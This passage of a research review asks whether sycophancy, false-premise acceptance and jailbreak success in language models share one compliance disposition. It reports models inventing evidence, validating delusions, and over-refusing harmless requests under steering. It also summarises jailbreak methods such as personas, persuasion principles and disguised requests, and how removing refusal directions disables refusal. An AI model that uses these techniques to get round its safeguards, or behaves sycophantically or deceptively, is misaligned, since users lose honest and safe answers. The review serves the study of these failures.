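| A difference-of-means direction in the model's activations | 0.74–0.78 |

Models could give high soundness scores because they favour the answer "sound" or because they fail to notice false premises. Favouring "sound" would raise the average score for both kinds of question, but it wouldn't by itself make them hard to tell apart. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed scores, a separation of 0.65 corresponds to a sensitivity of only about 0.5. So when models are asked directly, their answers mostly show poor discrimination, with some bias towards "sound".

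This tendency to accept a question's premises depends on the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B called most questions sound when Wagner asked, but it contested most of the sound ones when told to look for false assumptions. It seems to have followed whatever the prompt suggested, much as people agree when they don't know the answer.

The activations contain some information that the models' answers don't reflect. Wagner used a probe to choose which questions got the prompt about false assumptions. Llama then contested 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones, compared with 26% and 20% when the prompt was added to the same number of randomly chosen questions.

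But this isn't strong evidence that the models detected the errors and failed to correct them. Wagner trained the probes on labelled questions, so the probes may have learned to detect features that merely accompany false premises. Wagner also didn't check whether the models had learned the relevant facts, so some of these failures occurred at the first step.

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a small model that runs on users' own devices made up answers to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions but declined only 0.7% of 150 sound ones. The paper attributes the made-up answers to a failure to recognise false premises. However, a strong reluctance to object would fit these rates equally well, as it would the *RPCBench* results.

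### Stronger wording and more reasoning

Researchers can also keep the claim fixed and vary how strongly the user presupposes it. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, did this at five levels for about 13,000 claims, including the false claim that the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile. At the first and lowest level, the user asks whether the claim is true. At the second, the user expresses a tentative belief in it, and at the third, the user calls it widely accepted. At the fourth, the user requests an article confirming it, and at the fifth, the user demands a comprehensive report.

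Across the five levels, GPT-OSS 20B at low reasoning effort rejected 78.3%, 65.1%, 62.3%, 50.1% and 26.0% of false claims, while its acceptance of true claims rose from 60.0% to 83.3%. Sensitivity (*d′*) and threshold (*c*) can be estimated from these two rates. The table gives both estimates for four models with reasoning turned on, comparing the neutral question with the demand for a report. It counts neutral answers as mistakes, so the sensitivities are probably somewhat low.

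| Model | False claims rejected | True claims accepted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 78.3% → 26.0% | 60.0% → 83.3% | 1.04 → 0.32 | −0.26 → +0.80 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 78.9% → 52.9% | 66.9% → 87.2% | 1.24 → 1.21 | −0.18 → +0.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 79.2% → 63.3% | 68.6% → 75.0% | 1.30 → 1.01 | −0.16 → +0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% → 58.8% | 80.3% → 91.4% | 1.85 → 1.59 | −0.07 → +0.57 |

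The threshold rose in all four models. Stronger wording made them go along more whether or not the claim was true, as we would expect if they had a compliance disposition. Sensitivity fell much less, except in GPT-OSS. Even there it stayed near 1 for the first three levels and dropped only when the user asked for an article.

The top two levels also change the task. A request for an article confirming a claim is partly a request for one-sided writing, and a model may supply it without believing the claim. The increase in *c* therefore reflects both the user's confidence and the change in task.

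Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2–11 percentage points, but models with reasoning still failed to reject 37–70% of false claims at the highest level. At that level, GPT-OSS rejected 15.5% of false claims without reasoning, 26.0% at low effort and 29.6% at medium effort.

Reasoning helped Qwen 3 8B partly by making it object more often, even to true claims. Averaged over the five levels, reasoning raised its accuracy on false claims from 54.7% to 67.2% but lowered its accuracy on true claims from 76.8% to 69.8%.

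Sathyanathan and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 240 responses that supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty before supporting the claim. In 43%, it selected favourable evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. About 12% involved invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report. The uncertainty suggests that the model had often at least partly noticed a problem. However, a model can doubt a claim without knowing it is false, so these cases don't all belong to the third step.

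### Accepting a premise and validating feelings

Accepting a user's premise and validating their feelings are both often called sycophancy, but they can have different effects on safety. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user became increasingly distressed and eventually mentioned self-harm or harming others. Each conversation with a delusional user had a matching one in which the user was distressed but not delusional. In one delusion, the user believed self-harm had a spiritual purpose.

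Three of the six models suggested professional or social support much less often when the user was delusional. For OLMo 3 7B, the share of conversations with at least one such suggestion during the most dangerous phase fell from 66% to 22%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't have this problem and rarely confirmed a delusion.

The weaker models could still recognise distress. When the researchers asked them to assess the user's distress before replying, they rated it as moderate in 94–100% of the late turns without delusion and 88–99% of those with delusion. This resembles a failure at the third step, but the models may have recognised the distress only because they were asked about it.

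Aquilina and colleagues then looked at runs of consecutive turns in which a model accepted the user's premises. Longer runs were associated with slightly more suggestions of support in conversations without delusion (correlation 0.26), but with fewer in delusional conversations (−0.44). Runs of emotional validation were associated with fewer suggestions to a similar extent in both types of conversation.

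The difference probably depends on the premise. Accepting that someone is exhausted and can't cope gives a model a reason to suggest help, while accepting that their suffering is a sacred mission gives it a reason not to. These are only correlations, and they may partly reflect differences between models, since the models that confirmed delusions most were also among those that intervened least.

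One disposition could still increase both premise acceptance and validation. But a score that combines them would be a poor guide to safety, and a model could lower its score by accepting fewer true and useful premises.

### Going along without a stated opinion

In tests of sycophantic agreement, the user states an opinion, and researchers can trace it through particular attention heads. False-premise acceptance doesn't require a stated opinion or social pressure. *IRB* (2026) found that models that could identify a false premise from their own knowledge tended to attempt an answer anyway when given relevant retrieved documents. They did better when the documents were obviously irrelevant.

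In-context updating could explain some of this, but it doesn't easily explain why Minerva resisted a falsehood when the prompt asserted it but accepted the same falsehood as a presupposition. What the question is about seems to matter more. Linguists say that listeners "accommodate" a presupposed claim when they take it on so that the conversation can continue. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) use this idea in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

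Models can also make the opposite mistake. Nguyen and Salim (2026, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*) gave ten models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes, but when X was false, the models answered correctly only 48.3% of the time, averaged over four similar verbs. They often checked X instead of answering the question. Telling them not to check facts raised accuracy to 80.7%. Confusion about the task predicts this error, whereas a habit of saying yes or trying to please the user does not.

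Social cues still have some influence. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) asked seven models whether statements were true, and also asked them for study resources or academic papers about those statements. Most of the models objected less to false statements in the requests for resources or papers, and less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend. They also often softened their objections, and 29.4% of all replies to these requests mixed objections with affirmation. The third step is therefore partly a matter of degree, since a model can mention an error too gently for the user to take it in.

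Steering experiments tentatively link accepting false premises to deferring to sources. *Authority Bias in Language Models* derives a steering direction from trivia questions in which a "verified source" endorsed an answer. Adding this direction made GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3.5 27B give in more in SYCON's dialogues about false presuppositions. The effects in two OLMo models were smaller and could have been due to chance.

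Vennemeyer and colleagues' steering vector also made a model give in earlier on SYCON, but they built it from SYCON responses, so their result doesn't show that a direction for agreeing with stated opinions also makes a model accept false premises.

False-premise acceptance could correlate with the other two failures because models differ in what they know or whether they notice errors. Only cases in which a model notices the error and still says nothing are good evidence for a common cause, and researchers can't yet reliably identify them. The best candidates are the requests in Chen and colleagues' study, where the pressure comes from the task. Jailbreaks often use a task in the same way, for example by asking for a scene in a novel.

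In that study, all four models accepted fewer false premises when the prompt also told them to ignore their safety guidelines and not question the premise than when it only demanded a statement of fact without caveats. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 90% to 38%, and the other three models' rates fell by 22 to 51 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that wording typical of a jailbreak triggered the models' refusal training. If so, a model's defences against jailbreaks can also make it resist a false premise that it would usually accept.

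## How models refuse harmful requests, and how refusal fails

To refuse the crime-novel scene about copying a neighbour's key, a model has to recognise that the instructions would work on a real key, then decline to write them. It can fail at either step. If it takes the request for ordinary fiction, it isn't giving in to the user, because it hasn't recognised the harm. It comes closer to giving in when it recognises the harm and writes the scene anyway, much like a model that agrees with a user it knows is wrong. The output looks the same in both cases, so researchers have tried to tell them apart from the model's activations.

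### A single direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated difference-of-means directions from activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, measured at the markers between the user's request and the model's answer. They kept the direction that controlled refusal best.

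The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer made them refuse far fewer, and adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". These results are good evidence that the direction influences refusal.

In that answer, Gemma gave harm as its reason for declining. The evidence doesn't show whether the direction represents harm, refusal or both, because the models refused most of the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones.

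### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used models' mistakes to separate harmfulness from refusal. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the last token of the user's request were close to those for harmful requests it refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the closing markers, they were closer to those for harmless requests it accepted. The first position therefore seems to reflect harm and the second the decision to accept or refuse. The researchers acknowledge that the second position could also reflect harm, with the model misjudging the request as harmless.

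They therefore built a separate harm direction from the first position. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They asked models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". The table gives the typical answers.

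| Request | No steering | Steering with the harm direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

In the bottom right answer, the most informative one, the model said a harmful request could *not* cause harm after Zhao and colleagues added the refusal direction. If that direction represented harm, adding it should have made the model say the request could cause harm. The direction seems to push models towards words such as "No" whatever the question, so it looks partly like nay-saying. When a reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that saying "No" isn't the same as declining a request, the researchers accepted that the direction may simply elicit refusal words.

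Later work supports the separation between the harm signal and refusal. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), adding a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5 14B's judgements and 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the harm signal in a multilingual model was strongest around layer 9. The activation change that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm signal and grew about 37-fold between layers 4 and 18.

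Models may still differ in what makes them refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compared four models and found that refusal was linked to harm in two and to broader moral content in a third. The result for the fourth was unclear.

### One refusal mechanism or several

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal more likely, and that removing it stop refusals of harmful requests without changing the answers to harmless ones. They found sets of up to five perpendicular directions, and any positive mixture of the directions in a set also controlled refusal.

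Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because removing one in an early layer can weaken the other later on. The researchers so looked for directions that stayed as strong at every layer after the others were removed, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together let more harmful requests through, and removing four or more let through more than removing the difference-of-means direction did. If the directions were all versions of one mechanism, removing extra ones should have added little.

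Removing the optimised directions also had fewer side effects. Removing the difference-of-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3 to 8 points in seven models, but removing an optimised direction instead reduced this loss by 40% on average. Part of the loss therefore came from an imprecise direction and is not evidence that refusing and telling the truth share a mechanism.

Low similarity between directions is weak evidence for separate mechanisms. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found refusal vectors by three methods. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 but worked through largely the same connections inside the model, with an overlap of about 90% or more. This result doesn't refute Wollschläger and colleagues, who tested for independence directly.

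*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models. Some concerned harm, while others concerned requests that lacked information, exceeded the model's abilities or presupposed that it had a body. The directions for these kinds of refusal were clearly different, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, much like the refusal strictness factor across models. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. However, the steering in the main results was strong enough to push most refusal rates close to 100%, which would hide many differences between the directions' effects.

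Refusals varied more when the researchers removed directions. After they removed a safety direction, models still refused about 30–50% of requests in the groups unrelated to safety. A request that presupposes the model has a body contains a false premise, so this result is a hint that challenging a premise and refusing a harmful request rely on partly different mechanisms.

In a pooled test, however, a direction drawn from all 11 kinds of refusal reversed 70–87% of refusals, while 27 of the 33 directions drawn from a single kind reversed less than 25%. The kinds therefore seem to share a component that is hard to isolate from any one of them.

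### What fails in different jailbreaks

In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two explanations for jailbreaks that later studies still use. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt creates a conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation, where a model can interpret a request in a form that its safety training didn't cover. The model may not recognise that a disguised request is harmful. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, point out that a model might also recognise the harm in an unfamiliar form and still not refuse.

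In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for these differences in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They took one successful attack of each of three types and measured the activations it produced along the harm and refusal directions. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Type of jailbreak | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
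| Giving the model a persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Only the persona attack shows the pattern that a compliance disposition would produce. When requests were reworded, the model answered even though the refusal signal was present, which suggests that the signal doesn't reliably predict whether the model will refuse. The harm direction is also imperfect, because the researchers built it by comparing blunt harmful requests with ordinary conversations. A reworded request might score low partly because it is less blunt.

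The harm signal returns during the answer, which complicates the division into two steps. With a disguised request, the model can at first fail to recognise harm and then fail to stop once it is writing harmful text. But the returning signal may only reflect the subject of the text, since the comparison answers were about harmless subjects.

Which step fails may also depend on the model. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that adversarial phrasing seemed to affect harm-related features more in Gemma than in Llama.

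### What different jailbreaks have in common

Ball and colleagues tested whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism. They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and studied seven models released in 2023 and 2024. For each type that worked, they calculated a difference-of-means vector between the jailbreak versions of the requests and the plain versions. The average similarity between these vectors ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 across the four models they studied most closely. Subtracting one type's vector also stopped most jailbreaks of other types.

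To see how much of this effect came from a reduced perception of harm, they removed the harm direction from each vector and repeated the test. The table gives the percentage of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of the vectors' advantage over random vectors that disappeared when they removed the harm direction.

| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without harm direction | Share lost |
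|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2% | 48% | 72% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 2% | 40% | 69% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0% | 30% | 48% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 5% | 7% | 3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 0% | 58% | 73% |

Reduced perception of harm therefore seems to be a large part of the shared component in four of these models, but hardly any of it in MPT. It can't be the whole explanation even in those four, because the jailbreaks that lowered the harm signal most weren't the most successful, and one that worked on 96% of requests in Qwen lowered it relatively little.

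The shares are approximate, partly because the harm direction may also capture refusal. Ball and colleagues measured the direction at the end of the instruction, close to where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal decision. When Ball and colleagues averaged over the whole request instead, the harm signal dropped less in every model except MPT.

The remainder might be compliance or some aspect of harm that one direction doesn't capture. An earlier version of the study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), reported that a helpfulness vector was inversely related to harmfulness and refusal. That fits a compliance component, but some inverse relation is expected anyway because helpful answers and refusals are near opposites.

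The transfer between jailbreak types also doesn't show that they share a mechanism, because separate mechanisms that converge late in processing would explain it equally well. In every model except MPT, the jailbreak vectors pointed away from the harm direction, and adding the harm direction makes models refuse. Subtracting a jailbreak vector therefore pushes these models towards refusal, which should stop a jailbreak however it works.

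#### A direct test of compliance

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, built a compliance direction from instructions to be compliant. It was distinct from the refusal direction, with similarities of −0.18 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5 7B. Adding the compliance direction lowered Llama's refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6% and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%. But 56% of Llama's outputs with the direction added were incoherent or only partly harmful, and 42% were real compliance.

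Zhong and Li conclude that the compliant persona blocks refusal at a late stage, because removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%. But they had also added the direction at layer 20, so removing it there mostly undid the steering. Removing it at layer 18 had no effect, as expected, because it had not yet been added. Removing it at layer 22 restored the rate to 85.9%, which is better evidence that the direction still affected refusal after it was added.

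The experiment shows that pushing a model towards compliance can suppress refusal, but not that jailbreaks work by doing this. The direction may also be close to an instruction not to refuse, since some of the prompts used to build it asked for information without warnings or caveats.

### Persuasion

The jailbreaks most like ordinary social pressure use persuasion. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini in 28,000 conversations. They asked the model to insult the user or to explain how to make a restricted drug, both of which it had been trained to refuse. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

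In May 2026, the same team published *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on. They asked about six regulated substances in 126,000 conversations, and matched each persuasive prompt with a similar one that lacked the persuasion. Compliance rose from 35.3% without persuasion to 51.3% with it. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

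| Principle | Without persuasion | With persuasion | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment (the model has already granted an easier request) | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity (a shared identity, such as family) | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof (other people do it) | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity (time is short) | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking (praise for the model) | 19% | 26% | 7 |
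| Reciprocity (a favour from the user) | 24% | 31% | 7 |

If persuasion changes only the threshold for refusing, the overall increase corresponds to a rise in *c* of about 0.4. That is somewhat more than the 0.25 difference Gupta and Tanwisuth found between system prompts that encourage answers and those that encourage refusal. But without data on matching harmless requests, we can't separate a change in threshold from a change in how harmful the request seems.

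Several details suggest that the effect isn't purely social. Commitment accounts for about a third of the total increase, and it works by adding an earlier exchange in which the model complied, which also gives the model an example to copy. Some prompts gave the model a role in a short scene in which another character did the persuading. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that in one scene, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% when the request came from a sister instead of a stranger. The model may have been playing its role, or a sister may have seemed less likely to cause harm.

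How the researchers presented the request also affected compliance at least as much as persuasion did. Without any persuasion, compliance ranged from 19% to 57% depending on the presentation.

The overall effect of persuasion was smaller in 2026, but the requests had changed as well as the models, so the difference doesn't show that newer models resist persuasion better. The researchers also chose substances that models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain, so the results don't show how persuasion affects requests that models almost always refuse.

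### How much a compliance disposition could explain

No study here has sorted a representative sample of jailbreaks by the step that failed, so there is no reliable overall percentage. For persuasion, the best figure comes from Zhao and colleagues, who classified successful jailbreaks using Qwen2's own activations. About 75% of the persuasion prompts still registered as harmful, so a compliance disposition could in principle explain up to about three quarters of them. In Ball and colleagues' broader collection, 27–52% of the shared steering effect remained after removing the harm direction in four of the five models in the table, and 97% remained in MPT. These percentages are not shares of jailbreaks, but they also limit how much a compliance disposition could explain in most of the models.

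Chua and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to activate its harm and refusal directions together, before and during its answers, and average jailbreak success fell by 79%. Many of those jailbreaks may therefore have worked because the model recognised harm without linking it to refusal, which suggests a higher upper limit on how often this happens. However, the training also included examples of refusals and may have improved the model's recognition of harm.

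All these figures are upper limits, because a model can recognise harm and still fail to refuse for reasons other than a compliance disposition. For example, its refusal training may not have covered the form of the request. On this evidence, a compliance disposition could plausibly explain most persuasion jailbreaks and some that use personas, but few that hide the harm. It could explain more if it included a readiness to believe users. A model that believes a user's false claim to be a locksmith may conclude that a request for key-copying steps is harmless, and so have no reason to refuse.

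## Does changing one failure change the others?

The estimates for jailbreaks are only upper limits, partly because they come from studying one failure at a time. A more direct test is to reduce one failure, such as sycophancy, and then measure how often the model accepts false premises and how often jailbreaks succeed. If one compliance disposition causes all three failures, the other two should also become rarer by predictable amounts.

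### What a single variable predicts

Suppose that a single variable *C* controls all three failures. Intervention *i* changes *C* by an amount *a*<sub>i</sub>, and each unit of *C* changes failure *j* by *b*<sub>j</sub>. The effect of the intervention on that failure is then:

*E*<sub>ij</sub> = *a*<sub>i</sub>*b*<sub>j</sub>

Three interventions, each aimed at one failure, give a three-by-three table of effects. Each row is the same set of *b* values multiplied by a different *a*, so the rows are proportional and the table is "rank one".

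The table below shows an invented example beside one in which each intervention mostly affects its own target. Each cell lists, in order, the percentage-point reductions in sycophantic agreement, false-premise acceptance and jailbreaks.

| Intervention aimed at | One variable | Mostly separate causes |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 20, 12, 8 | 20, 1, 0 |
| False-premise acceptance | 10, 6, 4 | 1, 6, 1 |
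| Jailbreaks | 5, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |

In the one-variable example, the *a* values are 4, 2 and 1, and the *b* values are 5, 3 and 2. The intervention aimed at jailbreaks reduces sycophantic agreement more than it reduces jailbreaks, because sycophantic agreement responds most to *C*. The two examples have the same effects on the intended targets (20, 6 and 2), so a study that reports only those effects can't distinguish between them.

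Real interventions probably also do something specific to their target. That changes the three effects on the intended targets but not the six cross-effects, which must still satisfy:

*E*<sub>12</sub>*E*<sub>23</sub>*E*<sub>31</sub> = *E*<sub>13</sub>*E*<sub>21</sub>*E*<sub>32</sub>

In the one-variable example, both sides equal 240. Researchers could therefore test for a shared variable even with imperfect interventions, if they measure all six cross-effects precisely enough. One intervention isn't enough to test whether the rows are proportional, because it gives only one row.

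Comparing changes in percentage points can hide an intervention's equal effect on different failures. If an intervention shifts two failure rates down by half a standard deviation on a bell curve, a rate of 50% falls to 31%, but a rate of 2% falls only to 0.5%. Converting rates to positions on the bell curve before comparing them largely solves this problem.

Even if every intervention changed the three failures in the same proportions, that wouldn't prove that the shared variable is compliance, since damage to the model could also produce this pattern. An intervention that changes only its target failure shows that this failure can change on its own, but all three could still share a variable that the intervention didn't affect.

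### Steering towards sycophancy

Li, Fastowski and colleagues measured one of the six cross-effects in March 2026 (*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*). They steered six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards nine traits, including sycophancy, and recorded how often the models complied with harmful requests, both stated plainly and placed inside two simple jailbreak templates.

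Each vector was the model's mean activation on multiple-choice answers that showed a trait, minus its mean activation on answers that showed the opposite. The method comes from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), which took its sycophancy questions from sets about politics and language-processing research. A vector built from such questions may have more to do with matching opinions than with accepting false facts.

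Steering towards sycophancy generally raised harmful compliance, and steering away from it had roughly the opposite effect. Across the nine traits, steering usually changed harmful compliance by less than 15 points on plain requests. With jailbreak templates, steering on some traits often raised it by more than 30 points.

The sycophancy vectors also pointed against the refusal direction. To see whether this overlap explained the results, Li and colleagues compared each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with its effect on harmful compliance. In one of the jailbreak templates, vectors that pointed further against refusal raised harmful compliance more in five of the six models, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95.

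The exception was Qwen2.5 3B, with a correlation of 0.15. But its harmful compliance changed by only 1.4 points on average in that template, so there was little change to predict. Its correlations in the other two conditions were −0.82 and −0.94. Each correlation comes from only nine vectors, so even a value of −0.93 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.70 to −0.99.

The researchers then removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. The vectors' average effect on harmful compliance, across all traits and conditions, fell by only 15–25% in the five larger models and by 11% in Qwen2.5 3B, so this overlap was not the whole cause of the effect.

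Li and colleagues suggest that one direction captures only part of refusal, and that later layers may rebuild what the researchers removed. Chance could also account for some of the remaining effect, because the average counts the size of every change in harmful compliance, whether up or down. On plain requests, that average was only 1.5–4.2 points before the removal.

Still, removing the overlap shortens a vector very little, by only 2% if the cosine similarity is −0.2, for example. A reduction of about a fifth in the effect is therefore good evidence that the refusal direction carries part of it, though it is unclear what carries the rest.

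#### A geometric cause

A vector for coordinating with other AI systems made models comply with fewer harmful requests, even though that trait has no obvious bearing on harm. Li and colleagues conclude that a vector's effect depends on its direction, not on the trait it represents. If so, a sycophancy vector could raise harmful compliance just because it happens to point against refusal, which would be much weaker evidence for a shared disposition.

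The overlap may sometimes come from the meaning of the trait, though, rather than from chance. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights pointed towards the refusal direction and made Qwen models refuse harmless requests more often. These models may represent hostile text as harmful, and the refusal direction is computed by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones.

Random vectors can also weaken refusal. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, they raised harmful compliance from 0% to 1–13%. A sycophancy vector's effect on refusal is therefore evidence of a link only if it is larger than that of random vectors of the same size. Li and colleagues didn't make this comparison. General damage to the model wouldn't easily explain why reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect, but it could explain some of the smaller changes.

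They also didn't measure how much the vectors changed sycophantic agreement or false-premise acceptance in the same models, so nobody can check whether the effects are proportional.

An informal check of Llama 3.1 8B found no overlap between the features that contributed most to sycophancy and those that contributed most to refusal. However, it compared only a few features per layer, and it tested sycophancy using pressure from other AI systems instead of a user's opinion.

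### Removing refusal and measuring sycophancy

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) looked at the effect in the opposite direction. They used five steering methods to suppress refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, then tested the models on a wide range of other behaviours. Sycophancy increased significantly, one of the most consistent side effects.

Together with the results from steering towards sycophancy, this means that increasing either sycophancy or harmful compliance also increased the other, as we would expect if they shared a disposition. However, suppressing refusal had many other side effects. The models also did more to keep users talking and to encourage a sense of friendship, which isn't obviously a form of compliance. Of all the tests, only a set of expert-level questions was largely unaffected.

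Siu and colleagues describe these as observations, not as evidence of a mechanism. They tentatively attribute them to superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features have to overlap. An accidental overlap should vary from model to model, as the effects on moral judgement and some kinds of bias did. The effect on sycophancy was more consistent across models, which is some evidence for a real link.

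The sycophancy test was fairly crude. It had 110 prompts, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply showed even slight dishonesty that reinforced the user's existing views. The researchers cut off replies after 64 tokens, so the judge could have missed an objection that followed a friendly opening.

### One remedy for two failures

Irpan, Turner and colleagues reduced both failures with one method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (October 2025). They recorded a model's answer to a plain prompt, then trained the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contained a user's opinion or a jailbreak disguise. In Gemma 3 27B, this raised the rate of avoiding sycophancy from 67.8% to 79.5% and cut the jailbreak success rate on one test set from 76.4% to 11.0%.

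These results come from separate training runs on separate data. Irpan and colleagues don't report whether training against sycophancy reduced jailbreaks, or whether training against jailbreaks reduced sycophancy, so their results can't show whether the two failures share a cause.

The method should work on any failure that appears when someone adds text to a prompt the model otherwise handles well, so its success on more than one failure doesn't imply that they share a cause.

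The training against jailbreaks lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's threshold for refusing and also made it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Jailbreak success fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, while refusals of harmless requests that look harmful rose from about 6% to 25%. These rates correspond to a rise in sensitivity (*d′*) from about 1.1 to 2.6 and a fall in threshold (*c*) from about 1.0 to −0.6. Both estimates are rough because the harmful and harmless requests came from different sets.

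#### Training on one failure and testing another

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (June 2026), Gautam, Shah and colleagues ran the missing test on Gemma 3 27B. They trained one version of the model against sycophancy, one against jailbreaks and one against "frustration", Gemma models' tendency to write distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting their answers. Lower numbers are better in every column.

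| Training aimed at | Sycophancy score | Harmful compliance | Frustration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 |

The changes in sycophancy and harmful compliance were far from proportional across interventions. Training against sycophancy almost eliminated it but left harmful compliance about the same. Training against frustration raised harmful compliance by 38 points while sycophancy fell slightly. If these interventions had worked only by changing one compliance variable, sycophancy should have risen along with harmful compliance.

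Gautam and colleagues think the model trained against frustration learned to stay calm and keep engaging. That helps when a user rejects an answer, but it's the wrong response to a harmful request.

The result for training against jailbreaks is hard to interpret because the training didn't reduce harmful compliance. The sycophancy score is also unclear. It is supposed to be the rate after training divided by the rate before, but the paper's appendix gives rates of 0.267 before sycophancy training and 0.039 after, a ratio of 0.15. The 0.04 in the table therefore seems to be the rate after training, not the ratio. If the 0.42 is also a rate, training against jailbreaks made the model more sycophantic.

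A better test would use training that reduces the failure it targets. The version from Irpan and colleagues greatly reduced jailbreaks in the same model. Another method in the newer study, which matches the model's attention patterns, cut harmful compliance from 49% to 24%. Measuring sycophancy after either kind of training would show more clearly whether it changes too.

The sycophancy training was also narrow. On a different sycophancy test, where 50% would mean no sycophancy, it only reduced the rate from 91.7% to 88.3%. Training that barely carries over to another form of sycophancy couldn't be expected to reduce jailbreaks much, so its failure to do so is weak evidence against a shared cause. There is similar evidence from warmth training, which increased sycophantic agreement but left refusal of blunt requests about the same.

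### Side effects in models that have lost refusal

In *Behind Harmful Compliance* (April 2026), Kabir and Tiganj compared three versions each of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, all of which had lost most of their refusals. One version had its refusal direction removed, one was rewarded for harmful compliance, and one was trained to imitate harmful answers.

All six altered models became less truthful, scoring 3 to 17 points lower on TruthfulQA. Their answers to personality questionnaires also changed. Both effects were largest in the models trained by imitation, while the other changes differed between the two model families.

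The imitation models had also lost a great deal of general ability, especially Llama, whose score on school mathematics problems fell from 77% to 2%. Their lower truthfulness is therefore weak evidence of a link with refusal. The personality results are also weak evidence, because a model's answers to questionnaires often reflect a preference for certain responses more than a trait.

#### False premises as a side effect

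Kabir and Tiganj also asked the models about things that don't exist and counted how often the models made up information. This comes close to measuring false-premise acceptance as a side effect, because such a question presupposes that the thing exists, but the test doesn't check whether the model could have recognised the thing as invented.

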